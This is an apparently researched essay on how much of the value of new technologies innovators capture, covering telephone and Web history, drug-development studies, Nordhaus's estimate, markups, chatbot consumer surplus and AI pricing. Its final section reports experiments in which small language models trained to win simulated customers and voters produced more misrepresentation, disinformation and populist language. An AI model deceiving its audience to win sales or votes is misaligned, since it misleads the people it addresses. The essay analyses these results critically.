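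The history of American telephones seems to fit Tim Wu's Cycle, in which information industries start open and become closed. After Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1894, independent companies grew until they had slightly more than half of the country's telephones, but the Bell company later regained control. *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, a review of Wu's book by Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, questions how open the industry was before Bell regained control. Farmers' cooperatives ran some of the independents, but the larger ones wanted monopolies of their own and fought rules that would have made them connect with rivals. The review concludes that the Cycle is one of many possible patterns.

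The Web's protocol, the set of rules by which computers exchange pages, has stayed open for more than 30 years, and anyone can still publish a site without permission. But many of the services built on it have become concentrated. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, 2024) examined the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 150 countries in May 2023. In every country but Japan, Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages and shields sites from attack, served more of these websites than any other provider. The largest provider's share was 60% in Thailand, 29% in the United States and 14% in Iran. These shares measure how much websites depend on a provider, not how much the provider extracts from them, and a website can change its provider more easily than a person can move all their friends to another social network.

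Email shows how concentration can happen while a standard stays open. Anyone may run an email server, but Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* explains that the fight against spam has made this difficult. If a large provider decides that a small server's messages are unwanted, the server's operator has little recourse. Nottingham concludes that open standards may be necessary to prevent centralisation but are not enough.

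In the podcast *The Age of Extraction* (Turner Lee and Wu, 2025), Wu said that early enthusiasts wrongly assumed that platforms built on the open Web would stay open too. His main example is Amazon, which he said took about 20% of sellers' revenue some 15 years earlier. Washington Monthly (2025) reports that by 2023 Amazon's fees averaged more than half of sellers' revenue. Part of the increase pays for storage and delivery that sellers once arranged themselves, so not all of it is extraction. But sellers find it hard to leave because the buyers are on Amazon, and a rival can copy the Web's protocol, or even Amazon's software, far more easily than it can attract those buyers.

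### Conditions that kept technologies open

The five cases share some conditions, but no single condition was present in all of them:

| Technology | Public or charitable funding | Cheap for users to copy | Companies profit from a complement | Terms that kept improvements open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Web | Yes | Yes | Yes, such as online shops | For standards, from 2003 |
| Polio vaccine | Yes | No | No | No |
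| IR8 rice | Yes | Yes | Yes, fertiliser | No |
| Linux | Little | Yes | Yes, such as servers | Yes |
| Insulin | Only for the first version | No | No | No |

The polio vaccine and insulin were both released freely or cheaply, but only insulin became notorious for its price. Most people need only a few doses of polio vaccine, and governments and charities can buy them in bulk. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin every day for life, so they cannot wait for a better price. Insulin also kept improving, and the University of Toronto's terms let companies own the improvements. CERN's 1994 licence likewise let companies own their improvements to the Web's software, but a company that made its version proprietary would still have had to compete with free copies. Copying insulin is harder because it requires a factory and regulatory approval.

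Rules are easiest to set before anyone has large revenues to defend. Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today* reports that some groups were trying to turn the Web into a commercial product by 1993. Netscape, the first major browser company, did not exist until the following year, and CERN gave up little income and met little opposition when it made the Web free. Congress acted on insulin only after three companies had built large businesses on it. Berners-Lee now wants a non-profit body like CERN to lead AI research, but large investors are already in the field.

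Companies that charge for products or services used alongside a free technology can take the place of public funders, as they do with Linux. Google gives away the basic version of Android, its Linux-based phone operating system, and earns money from advertising and from its app store, where it takes a share of many sales.

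## Statistical studies of which medicines get developed

Medicine is the field where researchers can come closest to studying a whole class of projects instead of a few striking cases. Registries list drug trials, including trials of drugs that never reached the market, and doctors can measure a drug's benefit in years of life. A drug's profitability also varies for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, such as how many years remain on its patent when testing ends.

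These results may not apply to other industries, because patents protect drugs better than they protect most inventions, and insurers or governments often pay instead of the patient.

### Patents and long cancer trials

A US patent lasts 20 years from the filing date. Drug companies usually file before they test a drug on people, because a rival might otherwise patent it first. Longer trials therefore leave the company less time to charge a high price. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) tested whether this leads companies to neglect early-stage cancer, where trials take longest.

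Regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer. Trials can provide that evidence quickly if most patients die within a year or two. One trial for metastatic prostate cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body, took three years, while another for localised prostate cancer, which has not spread, took 18. A company paid for the first, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the second.

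If a company had patented each treatment at the start of its trial, the first would have had 17 years of protection left at the end and the second only two. Suppose both treatments bring the same benefit every year, and each year's benefit counts for 5% less than the one before. The share of the total benefit that falls within n protected years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 58% for the first treatment and 10% for the second. A 1984 law gives some drugs up to five extra years, which could raise the second figure to 30%. The slower treatment would still have much lower appropriability, so a company that follows the sV − C rule would tend to choose the faster one. Quicker drug discovery, with or without AI, would not change this, because the delay comes from the trials.

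Companies may also care too little about distant profits, which would discourage the same research. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much each cause contributes.

They matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates:

| Stage of cancer | Patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (returned after treatment) | Few, but not recorded | 17,679 |
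| Metastatic | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Localised | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | Does not apply | About 500 |

Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9% fewer trials. Adjusting for the years of life lost to each stage hardly changed this pattern.

This pattern alone does not show that companies pass over good projects. Early cancer might be harder to treat with drugs, or patients with advanced cancer might be willing to pay more. Even a government that cared only about patients would prefer quick projects, because people would benefit sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons.

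The first comparison was with leukaemias and lymphomas, cancers of the blood and lymph system. For these, regulators accept blood-cell counts and similar measures, called surrogate endpoints, as evidence that a drug works, so companies don't have to wait to see how long patients live. Blood cancers with higher survival rates had more trials, so difficult science and low demand probably don't explain the shortage of trials for other cancers with high survival rates. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers, which suggests that blood cancers are not simply easier to study.

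The second comparison was between public and private funders. When the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer public trials and 13% fewer private ones. Both favoured quick trials, but companies did so more strongly. Of the roughly 120 trials with a known funder that lasted more than 20 years, public bodies paid for all but six, and the recorded dates for those six are probably typing errors. However, about half of all trial records did not list a funder. Public bodies also often test new uses for drugs that companies have already developed, so their choices are not fully independent of what companies choose.

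Cancer prevention fits the same explanation. By the time of the study, US regulators had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer, and all six had relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials. For example, the makers of cervical cancer vaccines only had to show that the vaccines prevented infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes the cancer.

To estimate the years of life lost, Budish and colleagues assumed that survival from other cancers had improved as much between 1973 and 2003 as survival from blood cancers did. Five-year survival would then have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In their data, raising five-year survival from 0 to 100% adds 8.1 years of life per patient, so 13.2 points adds about 1.07 years. For all Americans diagnosed with the other cancers in 2003, that comes to about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at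 $100,000 per year of life.

The margin of error runs from $7 billion to $172 billion. The figure covers the whole cost of slow trials, only part of which is due to commercial incentives, since public funders would also do more research if results came sooner. It also assumes that other cancers could have had equally good surrogate endpoints. Levels of PSA, a protein in the blood, tend to be higher in men with more prostate cancer, but a drug that lowers PSA may not prolong life. If regulators accepted a poor measure, companies might do more research without helping patients. The evidence that companies avoid long trials is therefore much firmer than the estimate of what this costs.

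### Whether a vaccine earns less than a drug

VoxEU's *Vaccines drugs and Zipf distributions* argues that repeat sales alone do not make a drug more profitable than a vaccine, because informed buyers would pay at the start for all the years of benefit. Peter Swan reasoned the same way about durable machines. The article therefore rejects a popular explanation for the lack of an HIV vaccine, that companies earn more from a drug patients take every day, like insulin, than from a few injections. Some people do lack the money or foresight to pay at the start, which may reduce demand for vaccines.

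Kremer and Snyder give a different reason in *Preventives Versus Treatments* (2015). People buy a vaccine before they know whether they will catch the disease, and some are at much higher risk than others. They buy a drug once they are ill, when those differences no longer matter.

In their example, a disease would do $100 of harm to anyone who caught it. Out of 100 people, ten are certain to catch it and 90 have a 10% chance, so about 19 will fall ill. A company with a drug can charge all 19 of them $100 and collect $1,900. A company with a vaccine can collect $1,000, either by charging $100 and selling only to the ten people certain to catch the disease or by charging $10 and selling to everyone.

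Now suppose the vaccine would cost $1,050 to develop and the drug $1,850. The company would lose $50 on the vaccine and make $50 on the drug, so it develops the drug. Either product could prevent all $1,900 of harm if everyone who needed it got it, so society gains only $50 from the drug when it could have gained $850 from the vaccine.

The gap widens as the population includes more people at low risk:

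| Population | Expected patients | Drug revenue | Highest vaccine revenue | Vaccine revenue ÷ drug revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people certain to fall ill and 90 with a 10% risk | 19 | $1,900 | $1,000 | 53% |
| The same, plus 900 people with a 1% risk | 28 | $2,800 | $1,000 | 36% |
| The same, plus 9,000 people with a 0.1% risk | 37 | $3,700 | $1,000 | 27% |

Each added group would bring in new customers for the drug, but to reach that group the vaccine's maker would have to cut its price so far that its revenue would not rise.

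Kremer and Snyder estimated how HIV risk is distributed in the United States from a survey that asked people how many sexual partners they had had. The distribution closely resembled the one in the table, with a few people at high risk and very many at low risk. Their estimates of the revenue gap have changed. In *Why Are Drugs More Profitable Than Vaccines?* (2003), they calculated that a vaccine would earn about half as much as a drug, and they repeated that figure in *When Is Prevention More Profitable than Cure?* (2013). The version published in 2015 put the figure at about 26% if people differ only in risk, and about 40% if they also differ in income.

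The result reversed when Kremer and Snyder looked at the whole world. *Preventives Versus Treatments Redux* (2018) estimated that a company charging one world price could collect 44% of the total benefit of ending HIV with a vaccine, but only 38% with a drug. HIV is more common in poorer countries, which can make people's willingness to pay for a vaccine more equal. Suppose 100 people in a rich country each have a 1% risk and would pay $10,000 for a cure if they fell ill, while 100 people in a poor country each have a 10% risk and would pay $1,000. All 200 would pay $100 for a vaccine, which could therefore earn $20,000. A drug would earn at most $11,000, by charging $1,000 to the one rich patient and ten poor ones.

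So the theory predicts that companies prefer whichever product buyers value more equally, whether that is a drug or a vaccine. For HIV, which product that is depends on whether companies think mainly about American customers or about the whole world.

Kremer and Snyder also checked which products existed for 58 infectious diseases that US health authorities track. About 16% of the diseases that mainly threaten an identifiable group, such as those spread through sex or contact with animals, had a vaccine, compared with 56% of the others. The shares with a drug were much closer, at 73% and 78%. The difference between vaccines and drugs remained after they adjusted for the type of organism and for whether the disease usually begins in childhood. It was no longer statistically significant when they left out sexually transmitted diseases, so this is only modest support for the theory.

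The history of HIV prevention also gives some support. US regulators approved Gilead's drug Truvada as a treatment eight years before they approved it for prevention. For its newer drug lenacapavir, the gap was less than three years, from 2022 to 2025. But lenacapavir is injected every six months, so its success also fits the popular view that companies prefer products they can sell repeatedly. HPV is much more common than HIV, so the risk is spread more evenly. Kremer and Snyder estimated that an HPV vaccine would earn 55 to 80% as much as a drug, and companies have developed several HPV vaccines.

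### Companies that buy and shelve rival drugs

Kenneth Arrow's point that a monopolist gains less from a product that replaces its own also applies to products it buys. Questcor sold Acthar, a treatment for a rare form of epilepsy in babies and the only drug of its kind in the United States. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission accused Questcor of protecting a monopoly that had let it raise Acthar's price from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000. Questcor's new owner, Mallinckrodt, paid $100 million in 2017 to settle the case.

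Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for similar cases among more than 16,000 drug projects. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's own products or projects if both treated the same kind of condition by the same biological mechanism. After a purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue than other purchased projects. The two groups had progressed at about the same rate before the purchase, so the buyers had not simply picked up failing drugs. The drop was concentrated where the buyer had few competitors or where its own patent still had years to run, as Arrow's reasoning would predict. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the US competition authorities.

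From these differences, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 5.3 to 7.4% of drug-company acquisitions, or 46 to 63 a year, were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer intended to end the project. They inferred the motive from averages, and tested several innocent reasons a buyer might have for dropping a project that duplicates its own. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, which makes it less likely that buyers wanted the scientists rather than the drug. The result also held when the acquired company had only one project, so buyers keeping the best of several projects doesn't fully explain it. These checks make deliberate shelving more likely but don't prove it in any particular case.

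*Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission, examined individual deals, including licensing agreements, and had enough information on 3,193 of them from 2014 to 2018. Of these, 240 brought together closely competing projects. In 89 of those 240, just under 3% of all the deals examined, one of the projects later stopped without a clear technical or safety reason. The researchers defined competition narrowly and may have missed some cases. They concluded that public information usually can't settle why a company stopped a project, and that investigators would need the company's internal documents.

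Patients lose when a company buys a promising rival to its own drug and shelves it, a practice known as a killer acquisition. But banning such purchases could also do harm, because investors may fund start-ups in the hope of selling them to larger companies. The prospect of a sale may also encourage start-ups to develop close copies of existing drugs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore considered the overall effect of these acquisitions on society ambiguous. They estimated that without killer acquisitions, the industry's rate of drug development would be a little over 4% higher, so the practice explains only a small share of abandoned projects.

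### Control over gene data

Companies can also slow research by restricting what other scientists use. Around 2000, the company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. Celera sold access to its data under contracts that limited commercial use and barred customers from sharing the data. Its control over each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene and published the result. The public project had done this for every gene by 2003.

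In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams compared Celera's genes with others that the public project had sequenced over the same period. She found that Celera's genes had led to 20 to 30% less subsequent research and product development, including fewer diagnostic tests. The gap remained in 2009, although Celera had controlled the data for only about two years.

Six years later, Bhaven Sampat and Williams reached a different result in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), finding by two methods that patents on human genes had no important effect on later research on average. They found that companies and universities tended to patent genes that already looked valuable, so a simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes would mislead. Their first method instead compared successful patent applications with rejected ones. The second used the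 fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes getting a patent partly a matter of luck.

One likely reason for the difference is that a patent applicant has to publish the invention, so other scientists can read the gene sequence and often use it without asking, whereas Celera's customers had to sign a contract before they could see the data. Patents can still do harm in particular cases that an average doesn't show. Myriad Genetics used its patents to keep rivals from selling tests for two genes linked to breast cancer. When the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent natural DNA, competitors began offering cheaper tests almost at once. Together, the two studies suggest that keeping knowledge secret does more damage to later research than patenting it.

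### Paying for neglected medicines

If companies neglect some medicines because they are hard to profit from, raising the profits should attract more research. Amy Finkelstein tested this in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004). She studied American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable without changing the science, such as a 1991 recommendation that all babies receive the hepatitis B vaccine. Trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold compared with trials for similar diseases. This is good evidence for the sV − C rule. However, she found no clear increase in earlier-stage research, so companies may mainly have tested vaccines they already knew how to make.

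Tax breaks and longer market protection for drugs that treat rare diseases had a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite Wesley Yin's finding that the US Orphan Drug Act led to about 25 more trials a year between 1981 and 1994, although the effect faded.

Small subsidies can sometimes make a large difference to who gets a medicine. In the example with 100 people, the vaccine's maker earns $1,000 whether it charges $100 and sells to ten of them or charges $10 and sells to everyone. If a government added $1 for every dose sold, the maker would earn $1,100 at the lower price but only $1,010 at the higher one. The government would spend $100, and 90 more people would get a vaccine worth $900 to them in total.

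An advance market commitment goes further by promising the money before the product is ready. In 2007, donors pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis in children. Participating companies received a subsidy on their early sales and in return agreed to supply poor countries for years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine by 2016. Coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

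Nobody can say exactly how much of this the commitment caused, because the two vaccines differ in other ways. The first two pneumococcal vaccines were already well advanced when donors made the commitment, so it mostly tested whether companies would expand production and sell cheaply. The Serum Institute of India later produced a third, cheaper vaccine, but charities had helped pay for its development. The commitment is therefore better evidence that such commitments reduce scarcity than that they change which products companies invent.

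Antibiotic makers need a different kind of payment. Bacteria become resistant to drugs that people use often, so doctors reserve a new antibiotic for infections that older ones cannot cure. The more sparingly they use it, the less its maker earns. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following year.

In 2022 England's health service began paying Pfizer and Shionogi a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year each for two antibiotics, however much its hospitals used. The UK opened a wider version of this subscription scheme in 2024, with fees of up to £20 million a year for the most valuable drugs. A fixed fee removes the maker's reason to push sales, and hospitals can use the drug whenever a patient needs it without paying more. But the first two drugs were already on the market, so the pilot could not show whether subscriptions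 lead companies to develop new ones.

The UK buys only a small share of the world's medicines, so its fees would repay a company's research costs only if larger countries made similar offers. Under the PASTEUR Act, the United States would pay between $750 million and $3 billion for each important new antibiotic, but Congress had not passed it by the start of 2025, more than four years after its introduction. The World Health Organization counted 90 antibacterial products in clinical development in 2025, down from 97 in 2023, and considered only 15 of them innovative. The payments offered so far have evidently not been enough to reverse the decline.

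## Measurements of who receives the value of new technology

Drug makers can keep more of the value of their products than most innovators can. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators across US non-farm business captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices. This estimate is the main evidence against the claim that extraction is widespread.

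### How an initial share of 7% becomes 2.2%

Nordhaus starts with a competitive industry in which the price equals the cost of production, say $100. One firm finds a method that cuts the cost to $90. If it can keep 7% of the saving, it charges $90.70, so it makes 70 cents on each unit and its customers save $9.30.

The firm's share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the method and better products appear. After t years the share is αe^(−λt), where α is the initial share and λ is the rate at which it erodes. Nordhaus set λ at 20% a year, so a share that starts at 7% falls to 2.6% after five years and 0.9% after ten. The saving continues, and customers keep a growing share of it.

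To add up the years, Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows by 3% a year (g) and discounted future income by 10% a year (r). The paper does not print the formula that links these numbers to the result, but the standard one for income that grows or shrinks at a steady rate is:

innovators' share of total value = α(r − g) ÷ (r − g + λ)

Suppose an innovation saves $100 in its first year. All its future savings are worth 100 ÷ 0.07 = $1,429 today, and the innovator's part is worth 7 ÷ 0.27 = $26, or 1.8%. An initial share of 8.3%, the average of Nordhaus's eight main estimates, gives 2.2%. His own range was 1.3% to 3.3%.

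Nordhaus estimated the initial share by comparing productivity growth with property owners' income relative to total costs. If innovators had kept most of the gains, profit margins should have been much higher when productivity grew quickly. They were only slightly higher, and the eight estimates of the initial share ran from 5.9 to 10.4%. He could not estimate the rate of erosion from the same data, so he took it from studies of how long companies keep renewing their patents. Assuming slower erosion of 10% a year would roughly halve the estimated initial share, which would offset much of the effect on the final figure.

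Profits and productivity also rise together in booms, for reasons unrelated to innovation. Nordhaus blamed this for the failure of a more detailed version of the model, and it could have distorted the simpler estimates too.

### What the 2.2% leaves out

Nordhaus counted only profit above a normal return on investment, adjusted for risk. In the earlier example of a program that cost 2,000 to develop and earned 2,500, he would count at most 500, and nothing if one such program in five failed. His figure is therefore closer to measuring extraction than appropriability, which includes the revenue that repays development. People often confuse the two. For example, Collis summarised the result as 97% to consumers and 3% to firms in slides published by Ivey Business School.

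Nordhaus's estimate would also leave out some extraction. He looked for margins that move with productivity, so a monopoly that earned the same high margin every year would not affect the result. If a company raised the price of an old drug, as the insulin makers did, the increase would not count as a reward for innovation either.

The average can hide extreme cases. If innovators kept half the value of one innovation in a hundred and 1.7% of the rest, the overall figure would still be 2.2%. Nordhaus noted that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of their products, while farming became much more productive without making farmers or equipment makers especially profitable. The average also includes advances that nobody could charge for, such as better weather forecasts, so companies must have kept a higher share of the value of their own inventions.

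The data end in 2001, before the largest internet platforms had much revenue. Nordhaus expected capture to be even lower in the "new economy", because rivals could enter easily and information is cheap to copy. He calculated that the $5.8 trillion rise in the value of internet and computer companies would have been justified if they could keep 90% of the gains they created. At 7%, the rise should have been about $410 billion. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), investors overestimated the share of gains that companies could keep, which may help explain the stock-market bubble. Low capture was a good description of online toy shops, which rivals soon copied, but a poor forecast for Google, which went on to monopolise search.

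### The dispute over rising markups

Newer research on markups might show whether companies have begun to keep more of the value. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average US markup rose from 21% of marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median did not change. Companies that already had high markups raised them further and took a larger share of sales.

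Researchers cannot observe marginal cost directly, but they can infer it from company accounts. Suppose a firm has sales of $100, spends $60 on the goods it sells, and would raise its output by 0.85% if it spent 1% more on them. Its price is then an estimated 0.85 × 100 ÷ 60 = 1.42 times marginal cost, a markup of 42%.

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on that paper, found that its code had dropped 27% of the available observations, an exclusion not mentioned in the article. The missing companies included Ford, Delta and UPS. Most had not reported their selling and administrative expenses separately, but the calculation does not need those expenses. With the missing companies restored, the average markup in 2016 is still about the same, but almost all of the increase comes from finance. The method goes wrong there because companies' accounts count interest received as sales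 but usually leave interest paid out of costs. The estimated markup of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, reached 2,130%. Without finance, the average rose only from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35%, and the typical company's own markup fell.

The original team replied that outliers in the drug industry drove this result. Benkard and colleagues argued that the reply had removed only the drug companies with low markups. When they removed the whole industry, the result changed little. In the continuing wider debate, Baker and Scott Morton maintain that several studies using different methods all show American market power growing for decades.

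The claim that markups have risen broadly now looks weak, at least on these data. However, both sides find that the highest markups have risen and that sales have shifted toward companies with high markups. This is consistent with a few innovators keeping a large share of the value they create while most keep little. Some of the high markups may only cover development costs, though.

### Free services and what people would accept to lose them

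Many digital services have no price, so neither markups nor national accounts show what users gain from them. In a 2019 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure these gains directly by offering people money to give services up. The median American wanted about $17,500 to go a year without any search engine, $8,400 without email and $320 without social media. Most of these offers were hypothetical, but in a separate experiment on Facebook, the researchers carried out a few offers and paid people who stayed off the site. The median user in that experiment wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month.

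If the answers are roughly right, consumer surplus from free services is very large, and far more than advertisers pay for users' attention. But the question about search engines measures the value of having search at all, and most of that value would survive if any one company disappeared. Measuring what Google adds would require asking people how much they would pay to use it instead of Bing. Users also bear some of the cost of advertising when shops raise prices to cover it. People may also value a service mainly because everyone else uses it, as the students in the TikTok study seemed to.

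### Consumer surplus from chatbots

The same group has now applied the method to AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500, chosen at random. From the share who refused each sum, they estimated the average amount people would accept. They multiplied it by the number of users and by 12 months:

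| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum to give up chatbots for a month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median sum | about $3 | about $11 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The newest estimate, on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page, is $183 billion for July 2026. Value per user fell slightly after March, so the increase in the total came from new users.

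The average is far above the median, which means that a minority of users receive most of the benefit. Half of users would have given up all chatbots for a month for about $11. Judging from the published average and median, about half of the $172 billion comes from the part of people's valuations above $200 a month. These high valuations are the least reliable, since nobody actually had to give anything up. However, 12% of people refused even $500, and the estimate excludes any value above that amount.

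AI companies collected much less than this from consumers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with a forecast of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025. Even if all of that revenue had come from Americans, it would be 11% of the revenue and the July 2025 surplus combined. This share excludes sales to businesses, which would raise it, and it counts revenue rather than profit, so it is not comparable with Nordhaus's 2.2%. An article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), puts the 2024 surplus at $97 billion and the US revenue of four leading companies at about $7 billion.

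These figures are early, and the industry's investors still pay for part of the service, so the surplus could shrink once users depend on it. Repeating the survey after a large price rise would be a better test than any single estimate.

### The price of a given capability and of the best models

The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the lowest prices for running AI models on tests of science, mathematics and programming from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The programming estimate is based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall for programming.

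Most of the decline came from better software and training methods, which cut costs roughly threefold a year, and some came from cheaper hardware. Competition probably helped too. On the mathematics test, prices fell by a factor of 11.7 a year across all models but only 4.7 among open-weight models. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its price should already be close to cost. The faster fall across all models suggests that companies with proprietary models also had to accept smaller margins.

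Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar rate of decline, very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. The cost of scoring about 27% on one set of difficult mathematics problems fell threefold in eight months. Epoch cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in ordinary use, so the decline in practice may be slower.

Suppose a company launches a new capability and at first charges everything it is worth to users. If the price then falls fivefold a year, λ in Nordhaus's formula is about 1.6, and the formula implies that the company collects only about 4% of the capability's long-run value, before subtracting its costs.

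That reasoning applies to people satisfied with what last year's models could do. A company whose rivals use the newest model may have to pay for it too, every year. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the top-scoring model on each test became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models were larger and produced much more text while reasoning. If each word costs a tenth as much but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as many words, the better answer costs ten times as much. They warn that the best AI could become available only to those with large budgets.

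List prices have not risen in this way in 2026. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had charged $25 and $125 for an earlier model with restricted access. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also costs $8 and $40, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Identical prices can result from strong competition or from two companies watching each other and choosing not to compete, and we cannot tell which from the prices alone.

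A job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $16 on either model. It would cost $4 on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI lists at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Harder jobs can use far more tokens, so the total bill may not fall even if the price per token does.

### How innovators can keep little and still choose badly

All these measurements concern technologies that somebody built. A company compares sV − C across its possible projects, and it can choose badly even if s is tiny for all of them. Suppose it has one team and two projects:

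| | Social value (V) | Share collected (s) | Revenue (sV) | Cost (C) | Profit (sV − C) | Net social gain (V − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 995 |
| Project B | 500 | 3.2% | 16 | 5 | 11 | 495 |

The company builds B because a difference of about two percentage points in the share it captures (s) outweighs a doubling of the total value (V). Its profit of 11 is 2.2% of B's value, the same share that Nordhaus found, so an economist who measured B would correctly conclude that the public received nearly all of the value. But the public has lost half of what it could have had, because nobody built A.

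Low capture can even make the selection of projects worse. A project is profitable only if V is greater than C ÷ s, so a company that can collect 3% of a project's value will build it only if it is worth more than 33 times its cost. If the company could collect half, the threshold would be twice the cost. Low capture therefore leaves customers with most of the value of existing products, but it also keeps many worthwhile products from being built.

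## Experiments on AI models trained or told to sell

Researchers can copy an AI model, reward or instruct one copy to sell, and compare it with the copy they left alone. Histories of seeds and light bulbs don't allow this comparison, because they can't show what a rejected design would have become. But the researchers choose the reward or write the instruction themselves, so the experiments show how models respond to commercial pressure, not how often companies apply it or whether competition forces them to.

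### Training on what customers choose

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came close to reproducing commercial selection in a laboratory. They had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model had 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

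For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then played 20 audience members, who each picked a favourite. El and Zou trained the first model to write more like the winners. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They never asked it to be dishonest, and in the sales task they told it to stay true to the product description.

A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts for five kinds of harm:

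| Harm | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
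| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten rows. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by 15 to 29%.

"Disinformation" here means any number that was not in the source. The test rightly flagged a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. But it would also flag a correct number that the model added from its own knowledge.

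Some of the increases are large only in relative terms. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about nine misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Human reviewers agreed with 88 of the 100 GPT-4o verdicts they checked, but that sample is too small to show whether GPT-4o wrongly flags one text in a hundred, an error rate that would matter for harms this rare.

The study's best-known figures are from its abstract, which pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These results come from two different training runs of Llama, and the run with the 6.3% sales increase had only a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4% in votes. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and a 188.6% rise in disinformation,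 come from the same run.

The gains are percentage points above an even split, not increases in actual sales or votes. A gain of "6.3%" means that the simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the original's about 56.3% of the time.

Dishonesty explains very little of this success. In the run where Llama's misrepresentation rose by 14.0%, its share of misleading pitches rose by about a third of a percentage point and its share of customers by 5.9 points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, those pitches would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. Qwen's largest rise in misrepresentation came in a run where its share of customers rose by only 0.08 points. The audience was mostly rewarding something else, probably livelier writing, and dishonesty rose somewhat alongside it.

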